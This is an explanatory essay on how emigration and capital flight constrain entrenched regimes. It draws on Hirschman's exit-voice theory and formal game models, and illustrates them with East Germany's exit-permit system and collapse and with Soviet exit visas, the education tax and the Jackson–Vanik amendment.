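# Emigration and Exit as Limits on Entrenched Regimes

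## Exit, voice and loyalty: how leaving can restrain a ruler

An entrenched regime is a government that its people cannot in practice remove by legal means. They may still be able to leave the country, or to move their money or firms out of the ruler's reach. Political scientists call this exit. Rulers who lose workers, taxpayers and investors may treat the remaining ones better to keep them. They may also close the border, or be glad to see their critics go.

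The terms in this section come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert O. Hirschman that dealt mostly with firms. When a product gets worse, a customer can buy elsewhere (exit) or complain (voice). In a country, voice means trying to change a government from within, by complaint, protest, organising or voting. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people stay or leave later.

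Hirschman made two claims about exit and voice that are in tension. The first is that easy exit weakens voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about teaching move their children to a private one, and the school loses the people best able to explain what has gone wrong. Emigration can likewise act as a safety valve, stabilizing a regime when discontented people leave instead of protesting. The second claim is that a complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could leave. Hirschman's book did not settle when each claim holds, and Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, attributed much of the confusion that followed to the lack of mathematics. Hirschman returned to the question in a 1993 essay, after exit and voice had increased together in East Germany.

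### What changes when the organisation is a country

The book covers states only briefly. Hirschman (1978) took them up in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, beginning with people who had no state. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who thought their chief was too demanding or bad at finding food joined another band. Hirschman concluded that no state can exist where leaving is very easy and people do it routinely. He added that these societies could not withstand the centralised, "exitless" ones that developed elsewhere.

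In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that a merchant could send abroad, because it put wealth where a prince could neither see nor seize it. Adam Smith observed that a landowner cannot move his land, but someone with capital will move his capital abroad to escape a burdensome tax. In 1778 Turgot extended the argument to people, hoping that European governments would have to become just because the oppressed could leave for America.

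Hirschman was less optimistic about exit in the twentieth century. Capital flight, the rapid movement of wealth out of a country to escape loss or seizure, often hit governments that wanted to tax the rich or spread the gains of growth more evenly. So exit can restrain a ruler without helping most of the population, because it favours those who are able to leave.

The record of mass emigration is also mixed. The ships that left nineteenth-century Europe carried many actual or potential socialists and anarchists. Hirschman (1980), a reprint of his 1974 article *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, cites a study of rural Italy before the First World War which found that provinces with high emigration had a weaker socialist vote and less labour militancy. This is consistent with emigration acting as a safety valve for discontent, but the study attributed the contrast to differences in land tenure and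 farm organisation, so emigration may not have caused it. Many of the countries that emigrants left also extended the right to vote in the same decades, and Hirschman conjectured that the departures had made this safer for their rulers. He looked for research on this but found none.

In the 1974 article, Hirschman also considered the ruler's side, proposing half seriously that a state can control only two of three things: exit, voice and the amount of repression. Castro, for instance, wanted little voice and no all-powerful secret police, so he had to accept the loss of a great many skilled Cubans. Hirschman warned against relying too heavily on this rule, because permission to leave does not calm people who want to stay.

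A government's response to heavy emigration depends on more than how many people leave. Between 1956 and 1961, Ireland lost about 15 people per thousand residents each year. Emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, and in 1958 a national economic plan passed without opposition. East Germany, with similar worries, built the Berlin Wall. Hirschman left open whether the plan or a weakening British economy reduced Irish emigration in the 1960s. Either way, Irish politicians answered to alarmed voters who had stayed. Exit influenced the government there with the help of voice, which an entrenched regime does not have to heed in the same way.

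### Towns that compete for residents

Economists have a tidier account of the same force, called jurisdictional competition, in which governments treat people and capital better because both could move elsewhere. The usual starting point is *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, in which Tiebout (1956) asked how a town could find out what its residents would pay for schools, parks and police, given that each has a reason to understate the amount and let the others pay. His answer was to let them move. Each town offers a set bundle of services and taxes, and families reveal what they want by choosing the bundle that suits them best, much as shoppers do when they buy something.

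Tiebout's article held each town's bundle of taxes and services fixed and let residents sort themselves, so no town in it improves. The idea that competition disciplines governments, which people now use the article to support, came later. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) sets out this version, in which local officials who run things inefficiently or take too much for themselves lose their place, as a bad firm does. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can create pressure that benefits all residents.

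That would help people under a dictatorship, most of whom will never emigrate, but only if the ruler treats those who might leave and those who will stay alike. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, give Mexico between 1876 and 1929 as a counterexample. Its governments looked after the industries that relied on sophisticated technology, whose people had skills they could take elsewhere, and preyed on the general population.

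The model's other assumptions fare no better. Tiebout listed seven, and these are the ones that matter most here:

- **Residents move freely.** A dictatorship may demand an exit visa, official permission that a citizen must obtain before leaving the country. Departure can also cost a family its home, or bring reprisals on relatives.
- **They know what every town offers.** Censors can see to it that they don't.
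- **They have many towns to choose from.** The world has about 200 countries, and most of them turn away people whom they have not chosen. Tiebout's undersized towns, by contrast, go out and recruit.
- **Jobs do not tie them down.** Tiebout let everyone live on dividends. A doctor who emigrates may find that her licence is worthless abroad.

Hirschman also objected that the model excludes voting and all other political action, so residents can express a preference only by moving. That assumption is one of the model's more realistic features when applied to a dictatorship.

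### A game between a state and a citizen

Clark and colleagues turned Hirschman's scheme into a game between the state and a citizen to show exactly when a threat to leave works. Before play begins, the state has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, such as money, property or perhaps a civil right. The citizen then has three options.

- **Leave.** The citizen gets E, the value of life elsewhere compared with submitting. The state keeps the 1 and loses the citizen.
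- **Submit.** The citizen gets 0. The state keeps the 1 and also gets L, the value to it of a citizen who stays, for a total of 1 + L.
- **Complain, at a cost of c.** If the state gives the benefit back, the citizen has 1 − c and the state has L. If the state ignores the complaint, the citizen must choose again: leave (E − c for the citizen, 1 for the state) or submit (−c for the citizen, 1 + L for the state).

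Clark and colleagues call submission "loyalty", but no attachment comes into it. Their citizens submit because they can do nothing else.

Solving such a game starts with the last move. A citizen whose complaint has failed has already lost c, so only E matters now, and the citizen leaves if E is above 0. The state can predict this. If E is 0 or less, it can ignore the complaint and keep both the benefit and the citizen. If E is above 0, ignoring the complaint leaves it with 1 and giving in leaves it with L, so it gives in only if L is above 1. The citizen can predict the state's response, and so complains only when the complaint will succeed and leaves the citizen at least as well off as leaving at once, which requires E to be no greater than 1 − c.

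| Is leaving believable? | Does the state need the citizen? | Is complaint worth its cost? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (E ≤ 0) | Either way | Never | The citizen submits |
| Yes (E > 0) | No (L ≤ 1) | Never | The citizen leaves without complaining |
| Yes (E > 0) | Yes (L > 1) | Yes (E ≤ 1 − c) | The citizen complains and wins the benefit back |
| Yes (E > 0) | Yes (L > 1) | No (E > 1 − c) | The citizen leaves, though the state would have given in |

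Suppose leaving is worth E = 0.5 to a citizen, complaining lowers the citizen's payoff by c = 0.2, and keeping the citizen is worth L = 3 to the state. If the state ignores a complaint, the citizen gets 0.3 by leaving and −0.2 by submitting, and so leaves. The state would then get 1, compared with 3 if it gives in, so it gives in. Complaining therefore gives the citizen 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 from leaving at once or the 0 from submitting without complaint. If L were low, as it may be for an oil-rich ruler, the same citizen would leave without complaining.

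Changing only E, the citizen's payoff from leaving, changes the outcome. With the border shut and E at −0.5, the citizen submits and the state gets 4. With E at 0.9, leaving is better for the citizen than even a successful complaint, which yields 0.8, so the citizen leaves and the state gets 1. Hirschman's two claims therefore apply to different ranges of E. A believable exit option makes voice effective, but a very attractive one makes voice not worth the trouble. The payoffs also show why a state might be tempted to build a wall. Lowering E from 0.5 to −0.5 raises the state's payoff from 3 to 4, a gain equal to the benefit it would otherwise have returned to the citizen. The game leaves out the cost of building and guarding the wall.

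In a longer version of the model, the state first decides whether to take the benefit. It never does so if it needs the citizen and the citizen could believably leave. With the numbers above, the state has 3 if it leaves the citizen alone, and 3 minus whatever trouble the complaint causes if it takes the benefit and has to return it. The people with the most leverage may therefore neither protest nor leave, so counting protests and departures can be a poor way to measure leverage. Silence is just as hard to interpret in a closed country, because a state will ignore people who cannot leave whether or not it needs them. Clark and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the silence of North Koreans that their government could do without them.

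When everyone in the game has full information, nobody complains in vain, but real people often do. Clark and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, because a citizen may think the state is more dependent than it is. Uncertainty can also help people who cannot leave, since a state that cannot tell who is able to leave may give in to them too.

### What the game leaves out

The game requires L to be positive, so the state always prefers a citizen who submits to one who leaves. This rules out the safety valve, in which a regime benefits from someone's departure. The safety valve requires L to be negative for some people, such as an organiser who does the regime more harm than her work does it good. The ruler then has a reason to use a targeted safety valve, letting opponents leave while holding back people the state needs. Hirschman noted that many authoritarian regimes go further and deport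 their enemies.

The game also treats citizens as though they already acted together. Clark and colleagues say they set aside the problem of getting people to organise, which is the main difficulty under a dictatorship. Gehlbach built a different game around that problem, in which citizens and the ruler divide a total of 1. Citizens who have not organised get only what leaving would be worth to them, which is just enough to keep them in the country. If they accept a loss to organise, they can bargain, and they split with the ruler whatever both sides gain by avoiding a departure.

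Suppose that leaving is worth 0.2 to the citizens, and that the ruler would have 0.2 after they left. The citizens get 0.2 if they are unorganised and 0.5 if they organise, so they will organise if the effort uses up less than 0.3. If leaving is instead worth 0.6, they get 0.6 unorganised and 0.7 organised, so organising adds only 0.1. If the effort uses up 0.2, they organise in the first case and end up with 0.3, but stay quiet in the second and get 0.6. The better exit option has reduced voice and improved their treatment. Closing the border reduces what the ruler must concede but makes citizens more likely to organise. Gehlbach concluded that rulers typically gain by suppressing voice but only sometimes by suppressing exit, which may be why some dictators let people leave.

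In the game of Clark and colleagues, people who cannot leave have no power. Hirschman, by contrast, thought that people with nowhere else to go use their voice with special energy. His evidence came from party activists in American elections, who do not risk prison, so it applies only partly to dictatorships. Still, revolts do happen in closed countries, and the game with full information does not allow for them.

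### How a departure reaches the ruler

L combines several kinds of loss into one number. Clark and colleagues mention political support, legitimacy and continued investment. In practice, a ruler may be vulnerable to losing one of these and indifferent to losing the others.

Emigrants leave jobs empty. The damage is worst in a brain drain, when a country loses enough skilled people to harm it, because replacements take years to train. Where workers are plentiful, losing some may do no damage. Hirschman found no sign that nineteenth-century emigration left European industry short of workers.

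Wealth can leave a country faster than its owners can, and even if they stay. Emigrants may later send money back to people in their country of origin, and these remittances can end up supporting the regime they left.

Emigration can damage a government's legitimacy. A government that claims to have built a good society has more trouble explaining why people are queuing to leave than one that rules by force and makes no such claim.

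**Encouragement to protest.** People who watch their neighbours leave learn that others are unhappy too, and may find it less frightening to speak, which would lower c in the game. But the emigrants may be the people who would have led the protest, so emigration can either encourage protest or weaken it.

**Pressure from abroad.** Emigrants can testify and lobby in their new countries, and foreign governments can attach conditions to trade or aid. This pressure does not depend on L, so it can influence a ruler who has no use for the people who left, provided the foreign government controls something the ruler wants.

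## East Germany: open border, wall, exit permits and collapse

East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic, was a communist state founded in 1949 in the Soviet-occupied part of Germany. It became part of West Germany in 1990. Over those four decades, its rulers first left the border open, then closed it, then let selected people leave, and finally lost control over who left. They kept unusually full records of these decisions, which researchers have had access to since the state collapsed.

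### The open border and the Wall, 1949–61

In its first years the East German government let people leave, partly to rid itself of what it called "fascist remnants". But by 1961 about 2.7 million people had gone to West Germany, equal to about 15% of the 1949 population, and the young and well educated were overrepresented among them. Planners warned that the exodus endangered industrial development. It also embarrassed the government, which claimed to be building a better society than West Germany's.

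The government outlawed emigration in 1952 and fortified its border with West Germany. People could still cross from the Soviet sector to the western sectors of Berlin, a divided city deep inside East Germany. In June 1953 Soviet troops put down strikes and mass demonstrations. Bleiker (1993), in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany*, treats that uprising as an isolated case. For decades afterwards, open opposition came mostly from reform-minded communists within the elite, while unhappy ordinary people left if they could. In August 1961, with Soviet backing, the party leader Walter Ulbricht had a wall built around West Berlin. Annual departures fell to between 25,000 and 40,000.

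In Clark and colleagues' game, if life abroad is attractive enough, people leave even when the state would give in to their demands. Many East Germans were probably in that position. West Germany was richer and freer, its people spoke the same language, and it automatically gave entry and citizenship to every East German who arrived. The East German government could hardly have matched those advantages, so it made leaving more difficult.

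Gehlbach uses some of the same facts to explain why opposition stayed dormant in East Germany while discontent periodically erupted in neighbouring communist states. East Germans had a better alternative abroad. Protest was also more dangerous for them, because their country was on the front line of the Cold War, and they had no institution like the Polish Catholic Church to support them.

### How officials handled an application

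Legal emigration continued after the Wall was built. Between 1962 and 1988 the government let about 25,000 people leave each year on average, and they outnumbered those who left without permission by more than five to one. At first most legal emigrants were pensioners or people too ill to work. In 1971 officials drew up a secret list of acceptable grounds for leaving, including family reunification and marriage abroad.

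In 1976 the interior minister said privately that the state should also release people with a "hostile, negative attitude" who would not stop asking to go. Order 6/77 formalized this the following year by letting officials approve such applications to avert a danger to national security or public order. They first had to consider whether the applicant's motives were genuine, whom the applicant would join in the West, whether attempts at discipline had worked, what ties the applicant would keep to East Germany, and how the population and other would-be emigrants would react.

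Applicants for an exit permit wrote to the local council and then had to justify the request in person. If the council saw some prospect of approval, it sent the file to the local unit of the Stasi, the secret police, which passed it up through a district office and a central one to the Stasi's deputy heads. After 1983, Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, also had to approve every successful application. Officials often stalled by asking for more documents or another visit, and many applicants never got an answer. When officials decided, they usually told the applicant in person, without giving reasons. They avoided delivering refusals around national holidays in case people reacted badly.

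Officials typically refused a first application to see who would try again. They offered applicants better housing or a better job if they withdrew, and showed them letters from emigrants begging to come back. Those who persisted might lose their jobs or university places, and so might their relatives. Some applicants went to prison. Applying to emigrate was technically illegal until 1983. East Germany imprisoned about 110,000 people for political crimes between 1960 and 1989, and estimates of the share whose charges included trying to leave range from 40 to 75%.

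Horz and Marbach (2020), in *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, reassembled East Germany's secret prisoner database and found that the state jailed more people for trying to cross the border when job prospects in West Germany improved. To separate this from other changes over time, they compared occupations whose prospects had changed by different amounts.

West Germany sometimes paid for the release of East Germans, especially political prisoners, usually through a network of churches. By one estimate, these payments accompanied about 5% of successful emigrations, so they cannot explain most approvals. But the regime also considered the expense of keeping its opponents. Mielke told fellow Stasi leaders that political prisoners "are eating our food" and asked why they should not leave.

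### Why the regime punished people before letting them go

Mielke in effect treated emigration as a targeted safety valve. In *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, Steinert and Dworschak (2022) use East German data for 1984 to 1989 to argue that jailing opponents had a further drawback for the ruler because it encouraged later protest. Prisoners formed networks inside, and their prison terms gave them the standing to lead resistance after their release.

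Once people know that the state gives exit permits to troublemakers, anyone who wants to live in the West has a reason to make trouble. The political scientists Michel, Miller and Peters (2023) argue that East Germany avoided this problem by making applicants suffer first. Suppose life in the West is worth 10 to a committed opponent and 4 to someone whose main complaint is a damp flat. If the harassment and lost work that come with applying subtract 6, only the opponent will apply. The state learns who its determined enemies are without searching for them, and it can adjust the punishment to let out more people or fewer.

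However, persistence is an imperfect signal. Someone separated from a fiancé in Munich might put up with as much harassment as a dissident would, and 59% of the first applications that Michel, Miller and Peters examined cited family reasons.

The study used a random sample of 600 files from the civilian archive in East Berlin, drawn from a list of 27,856 that were open at some point in the 1980s. Of these, 540 were emigration applications. Privacy rules barred copying, so German-speaking assistants read more than 20,000 pages in the archive and coded each case by hand. Applicants counted as active opponents if the file recorded something they had done, such as joining an opposition group, contacting a Western journalist or quitting the party for political reasons, but not if it recorded only private grumbling.

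The regime approved 29% of first applications and put 59% of first-time applicants under surveillance or in prison. The estimates below adjust for the year and the applicant's sex, age and occupation. They also adjust for the length of the file, because officials who looked harder at someone would have found more opposition.

| Applicant | Chance of approval | Chance of surveillance or prison |
|---|---|---|
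| Any active opposition | Up 12 percentage points, or about half | Up 15.5 points |
| Protest, opposition groups or Western contacts | Up 20 points, or about 77% | Up 23 points |
| Professional, compared with unemployed | Down by more than half | Down 18 points |
| Over sixty | Just above 60%, against about 25% for others | Much lower |

The effect of opposition nearly tripled between first applications and fourth or later ones, but it did not grow with how many years a person had waited. Applicants who complained about work or housing did worse than others, perhaps because the state could placate them with better jobs or housing.

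This is good evidence that opposition helped people get out, but the reason is harder to tell from the files. The results for repeat applicants could mean that the regime had identified its most determined opponents and wanted them gone, or that weary officials gave way to whoever complained the most. Order 6/77 and the interior minister's remarks make deliberate selection more likely.

The evidence that the state held on to valuable people is weaker. Only about 5% of the applicants, roughly 30 people, were professionals, and neither education nor field of work predicted the outcome. Some files do record this motive, for instance where officials refused to let medical staff leave because patients would suffer. All the files come from East Berlin, where emigration was most politically sensitive, so officials elsewhere may have decided differently.

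### The wave of 1984

By 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy. Many Western countries had stopped lending to the communist bloc after the Polish government suppressed the Solidarity movement. West Germany agreed to two loans of a billion Deutschmarks each, on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, also pressed East Germany to accept an international document that recognised the right to apply for family reunification. In September 1983 East Germany gave emigration a legal basis for the first time, for people with family abroad.

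East Germans interpreted "family" broadly and cited even very distant relatives. First-time applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Emigration rose from an average of 32,800 a year to 74,000 in 1984 and 56,900 in 1985, about 65,200 more departures than usual over the two years.

Officials still chose who could go, and they hoped that one large release of "enemies, criminal elements and incorrigibles" would settle the matter. But most of those who left were not people a regime would be glad to lose. In the first half of 1983, pensioners made up 40% of emigrants and former prisoners another 10%. A year later, the two groups together made up less than a tenth, and nearly half of the emigrants were skilled or semi-skilled workers. The departures did hurt the opposition, since some groups lost so many members that they could not act for a time.

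The political scientist Hans Lueders used the state's own crime records to find out what the wave did to the places people had left. Crime might have changed after 1984 for many reasons, so a simple comparison of the years before and after would prove little. He therefore divided the counties into those with emigration rates above and below the median in 1984, and compared how crime changed in each. This method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of emigration as

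(high-emigration counties after − before) − (low-emigration counties after − before).

It relies on the assumption that crime would have followed parallel paths in both sets of counties if the wave had not happened.

| Type of crime | Estimated effect in 1985 | Estimated effect over all later years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crime, such as theft | −5.7% | −9.2% |
| Illegal border crossing, including attempts | −15% | More than +200% |
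| Other political crime | −12.7% | No clear change |

The safety valve seemed to work in the year after the wave, but border crime began to rise in 1987. Nationwide, the number of people recorded for illegal crossings or attempts rose from about 5,000 a year before the wave to more than 13,200 afterwards.

Lueders explains the reversal in two ways. First, each emigrant gave friends and relatives at home another contact in the West who could help them and be cited in their applications. Second, those who stayed saw that people who defied the state got out, and some copied them. Petitions to the government about exit permits rose by about 51% in the high-emigration counties, again from 1987. According to an internal government report, each approved exit usually produced one or two new applicants. If so, the state could never clear the queue by approving applications, because each approval would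 add at least as many applicants as it removed.

Lueders doubts that the police were simply catching more people at the border, because enforcement there changed little and successful escapes also rose, from about 3,450 to 5,550 a year in West German statistics. The fall in ordinary crime is less certain. It disappears when he measures crime per resident, so it may partly reflect a shrinking population. Emigration alone can hardly have shrunk the population enough, since the 74,000 people who left in 1984 came from a country of nearly 17 million. He also had crime data for only three years before the wave, a short record for judging whether crime had been following parallel trends across the counties.

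These results are a problem for the screening argument. Harassment was supposed to deter everyone except committed opponents, but after 1984 more and more people were willing to risk prison to leave. The regime could choose its emigrants quite carefully and still not control what others learned from their departure.

### Flight and protest in 1989

In May 1989 Hungary's reform-minded communist government began dismantling the fortifications on its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary, and 661 of them fled across the border in August during the Pan-European Picnic. On 11 September Hungary broke an agreement with East Germany and opened the border. Within three days 15,000 East Germans had reached the West.

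Others took refuge in West German embassies in Prague, Warsaw and Budapest. At the end of September the two German governments agreed to take them to West Germany on special trains through East Germany. When the news spread, the East German authorities struggled to keep more people from boarding. Within days the embassies had filled again, and trains carried out another 7,600 people. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under such regimes. The embassy occupations fit that description, since thousands of people together forced two governments to negotiate over them.

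Protest inside the country had begun before the Hungarian border opened. Scattered demonstrations took place in 1988, and in the spring of 1989 people boycotted rigged local elections and protested against them. The protests grew much larger in the autumn. In Leipzig people gathered every Monday after prayers at the Nikolaikirche, a Protestant church. On 2 October police violently broke up a crowd of 25,000. A week later 70,000 came, and the week after that 120,000. Erich Honecker, who had succeeded Ulbricht as party leader, fell from power on 18 October. On 4 November more than half a million people demonstrated in East Berlin.

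Some marchers shouted "we want out", and others answered "we're staying here". In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) reports that activists told him the reply could mean "we're staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". The government had reason to take this as a threat because it had spent years getting rid of its critics.

On 9 November the leadership agreed on new travel rules meant to slow departures, since people would still have to apply for a passport and obtain Western currency. But Günter Schabowski, the government's spokesman, announced that East Germans could travel abroad immediately, without prior permission. Crowds went to the Berlin Wall that night. Superiors told the commander of one crossing to let the "more aggressive" people through with a stamp that would prevent their return. Officials were still trying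 to send troublemakers away and keep everyone else, but the crowds were too large, and the guards opened the border.

### Why leaving and protest grew together

For most of East Germany's history, emigration took the place of protest, but in 1989 the two reinforced each other. Hirschman gave two reasons. First, the state suddenly lost control of a border it had controlled for 28 years, and he thought East Germans took this as a sign that its authority was failing in general. Second, the exodus roused people who wanted to stay and reform the country and who might otherwise have kept quiet.

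How openly people left probably mattered too. The whole country knew about the departures in 1989, but a Protestant bishop quoted by Hirschman complained that the emigrants of 1984 had gone secretly and quietly.

Gehlbach's model can fit this pattern if departures also leave the ruler worse off. A better exit option alone gives citizens less reason to organise. In the earlier example, where each side would have 0.2 if the citizens left, organising gained the citizens 0.3 before costs. If leaving becomes worth 0.4 to them, the gain falls to 0.2. But if their departure would also leave the ruler with nothing, the gain returns to 0.3. Any fall in the danger of protesting would then make people more likely to organise than before.

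East Germany's leaders came to fear the departures more. Honecker had said he would not shed a single tear for people who wanted to leave. On 12 October, while he was still in office, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, declared in the party newspaper that socialism needed everybody. By early November about 10,000 people were leaving each day. Bleiker describes hospitals, public transport and factories that barely functioned or had stopped, and army units that could not make up for the missing workers.

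Loyalty also helps to explain who protested, and Gehlbach distinguishes two kinds. Attachment to a country can make people reluctant to leave, which allows a ruler to treat them worse. It can also make them feel obliged to improve the country, which makes protest easier to bear. Many of those who marched in October had earlier stayed silent while others fled, so he thinks their loyalty at first mostly helped the ruler.

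The sociologist Steven Pfaff argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) that mass flight gave protesters a focal point, an event that many people could react to at once without anyone having to organise them. He thinks that a popular revolt under such close surveillance needs a trigger from outside the political system. In earlier work with Hyojoung Kim, which Gehlbach summarises, he found an inverted U across counties and municipalities. Places with more departures had more protest up to a point, beyond which they had less.

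Emigration may have emboldened some people and removed others who would have protested, but the evidence is a correlation, and places that lost many people may have differed in other ways. Still, this explanation fits what happened to opposition groups in the 1980s, when members left so often that those who remained hardly knew one another. If emigration had both effects, Hirschman could be right that it encouraged protest in 1989, and the Stasi could have been right, for a while, that letting people leave in 1984 would reduce dissent.

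### Other explanations for the collapse

Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations in Leipzig from 25 September to 18 December, peaking at more than 300,000 people on 6 November. Protests can cascade in this way because people in a dictatorship hide their opinions. Each march shows others how many people share their views, and some of them join the next one.

Suppose ten people will each protest only if enough others already are. One needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next two, and so on up to nine. The person who needs nobody starts, and all ten end up protesting. If the person who needs one other emigrates, only one person protests, because everyone else needs at least two others. But if that departure also emboldens the others, so that each needs one fewer companion than before, all nine who remain will protest. If the person who originally needed two others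 also leaves and nobody becomes any bolder, only one person protests again. This is the same rise and fall that Pfaff and Kim found.

A cascade can explain how the marches grew so quickly, and the exodus could still have triggered it. Anger over the rigged elections might also have started a cascade, but the protests that spring stayed small, and the large ones came after Hungary had opened its border.

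Soviet troops had saved the East German government in 1953 and intervened in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but under Mikhail Gorbachev the Soviet Union stopped propping up its allies by force. This change explains much that emigration cannot, including why communist rule ended across the region in the same year, even in Poland, which had no comparable exodus. It probably contributed to the exodus too, since Hungary would hardly have opened its border if it had expected a Soviet invasion.

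Soviet restraint does less to explain the timing of the crisis. East Germans could see earlier in 1989 that the Soviet Union was tolerating reform in Poland and Hungary, but few of them protested in the streets until September. The East German government also still had its own armed police, and the Chinese government had used its own army to crush protests in Beijing that June. The regime probably could not have fallen as it did if Soviet troops had stepped in, but the flight through Hungary better explains why the crisis came that autumn.

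East Germany depended on Western credit to pay for imported consumer goods and generous welfare programmes, which helped keep people quiet. That dependence gave West Germany leverage over it in 1983, and the reform that followed increased the demand to leave. Debt may also have made a massacre look too expensive. But the country had been in financial trouble for years, so debt alone cannot explain why the regime fell in 1989. It better explains why the government could not go back to a fully closed border.

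East Germany's leaders had more to fear from reform than their Polish or Hungarian counterparts did, because their country had little national identity of its own. Poland would have remained a distinct nation after reform, but an East Germany with free elections and an open border had little reason to exist beside a richer West Germany. Many dissidents hoped for a better kind of socialism, and in December 1989 they began talks with the government. But people went on leaving and demonstrating after the Wall had opened, and politicians brought the first free election forward from May to March 1990. The winning coalition favoured rapid unification, which followed on 3 October.

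West Germany also gave East Germans citizenship on arrival, so they did not have to win asylum or find an employer to sponsor them, requirements that stop many people from leaving other dictatorships. Few emigrants since have had automatic citizenship in a rich democracy, so most dictatorships could probably open their borders without losing people on the same scale.

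## The Soviet Union: exit visas, refuseniks and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

West Germany took in East Germans who wanted to leave and sometimes paid for their release. Soviet Jews knew that Israel would admit them, and from 1972 their allies in the United States Congress proposed withholding trade benefits until the Soviet Union let people emigrate. That proposal became the Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of the US Trade Act of 1974. People still disagree about whether it worked.

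### Applying to leave

A Soviet citizen needed an exit visa to emigrate, and officials granted one only to people with relatives abroad. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *Degrading Process Discourages Many Soviet Jews from Applying for Visas*, a relative in Israel first had to obtain an affidavit called a *vyzov*. The Finnish embassy in Tel Aviv certified it because Israel and the Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations.

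The applicant then spent about half a year assembling papers for OVIR, the office that handled visas. According to *Helping Workers Leave the Soviet Union*, a letter from the applicant's employer was among the hardest to get. A factory manager had to testify that the worker was decent and law-abiding and that the factory would not suffer from the departure, so the workers a factory needed most had the most trouble applying. Managers were afraid to sign, and workers who asked for the letter risked losing their jobs.

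Officials could refuse exit visas for almost any reason. In September 1977 a visa officer in Vladimir told Victor Nekipelov that he had no reason to go to Israel and "nothing to do there". *The Right to Leave, November 1977* (Chronicle of Current Events, 2024) includes the exchange, which an underground bulletin recorded at the time.

Access to state secrets was a common ground for refusing exit visas. Lezina (2020) explains in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* that security clearances affected the careers of millions of Soviet employees, and that the secret police issued them partly on the basis of loyalty. A clearance could help someone's career but later prevent them from emigrating. Most people refused on this ground were Jews in scientific and technical work, but Paskevichyan, in *OVIR*, also describes Hrach Hovsepian, an Armenian who had worked at a computer research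 institute in Yerevan.

Applicants whom the state turned down became known as refuseniks. Many had already lost their jobs for applying. One biophysicist in the Odessa region, who had run a hospital laboratory, had to work as a loader. A group in Kiev wrote that most of them had been fired and were still out of work, and that officials threatened them with prison for going to synagogue.

The Soviet government sometimes tried the targeted safety valve too. It let more than 2,000 Jews leave in 1969, and *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Freedman, 1982) suggests that it may have hoped the emigration movement would fade once its leaders had gone. Instead more people applied, much as they did in East Germany after 1984. The government turned to show trials, and in December 1970 a Leningrad court sentenced two people to death for planning to hijack a plane. After an international outcry,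 the authorities reduced the sentences to prison terms. In March 1971 activists staged a sit-in at the Soviet parliament, and the government soon let many of them leave.

### The diploma tax

On 3 August 1972 the Soviet government decreed that emigrants with a higher education must repay its cost. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a history by a former refusenik, lists the charges posted in visa offices. They ranged from 4,500 to 12,000 roubles for a diploma, plus 5,100 for a candidate of science degree, roughly a PhD. Young engineers and scientists earned about 100 to 120 roubles a month. Even at the higher wage, the lowest diploma charge was more than three years' pay, and the highest, combined with the charge for a candidate's degree, was nearly twelve years' pay.

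In principle, an exit tax is a milder response to brain drain than a ban, because the state recovers the cost of training people and still lets those willing to pay leave. But Soviet graduates already had to work for three years wherever the government sent them, and emigrants gave up their property and pensions. Vladimir Mash, an economist at Moscow State University, calculated that these losses exceeded the tax. Jewish activists opposed paying at all because they expected the authorities to invent new charges or restrictions if people managed to raise the money.

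Freedman lists several possible motives for the tax besides keeping scientists at home, including raising foreign money for Western technology and placating Arab governments, which disliked seeing skilled people of military age move to Israel. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly called the tax a bureaucratic bungle.

The education tax raised little. According to Politburo minutes published in a Russian journal in 1996, Brezhnev read out the figures at a meeting on 20 March 1973. Of the 28,816 Jews who emigrated in 1972, 912 had paid the tax, for a total of 4.4 million roubles. In the first two months of 1973, 393 of 3,318 had paid a total of 1.56 million. The average payment in 1973 was about 3,970 roubles, which was below the lowest official rate, so some people must have received a reduction.

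Senator Henry Jackson had formally introduced his amendment five days before the meeting. Brezhnev complained that the fuss over the tax was endangering his visit to the United States and the trade benefits he wanted. "Why do we need this million?" he asked. He proposed to keep the tax on the books but stop collecting it. He also wanted officials to get the order by word of mouth, because some might blurt out that the change was tactical.

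Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, warned his colleagues that doctors and engineers were leaving and that even members of the Academy of Sciences were applying to go. The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, said they should not release people they wanted to keep. Brezhnev agreed and said they should hold back mid-level specialists too. Educated people no longer had to pay to leave, but the state could still refuse them permission.

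The minutes are better evidence than any emigration statistics that Jackson's campaign had an effect, because they record Soviet leaders discussing his bill as a reason to change policy. But the bill was not yet law, and the leaders could still hope to block it.

### What the law required

The amendment, section 402 of the Trade Act, covers countries with a "nonmarket economy", which in 1974 meant communist states. The official text, in GovInfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, names three practices that disqualify a country:

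- denying its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate;
- putting more than a nominal tax on emigration or on the documents needed for it;
- charging citizens more than a nominal amount because they want to emigrate.

A disqualified country cannot receive the ordinary tariff rates that most US trading partners receive, then known as most-favoured-nation status. It also cannot receive US government credits, credit guarantees or investment guarantees, or conclude a commercial agreement with the president.

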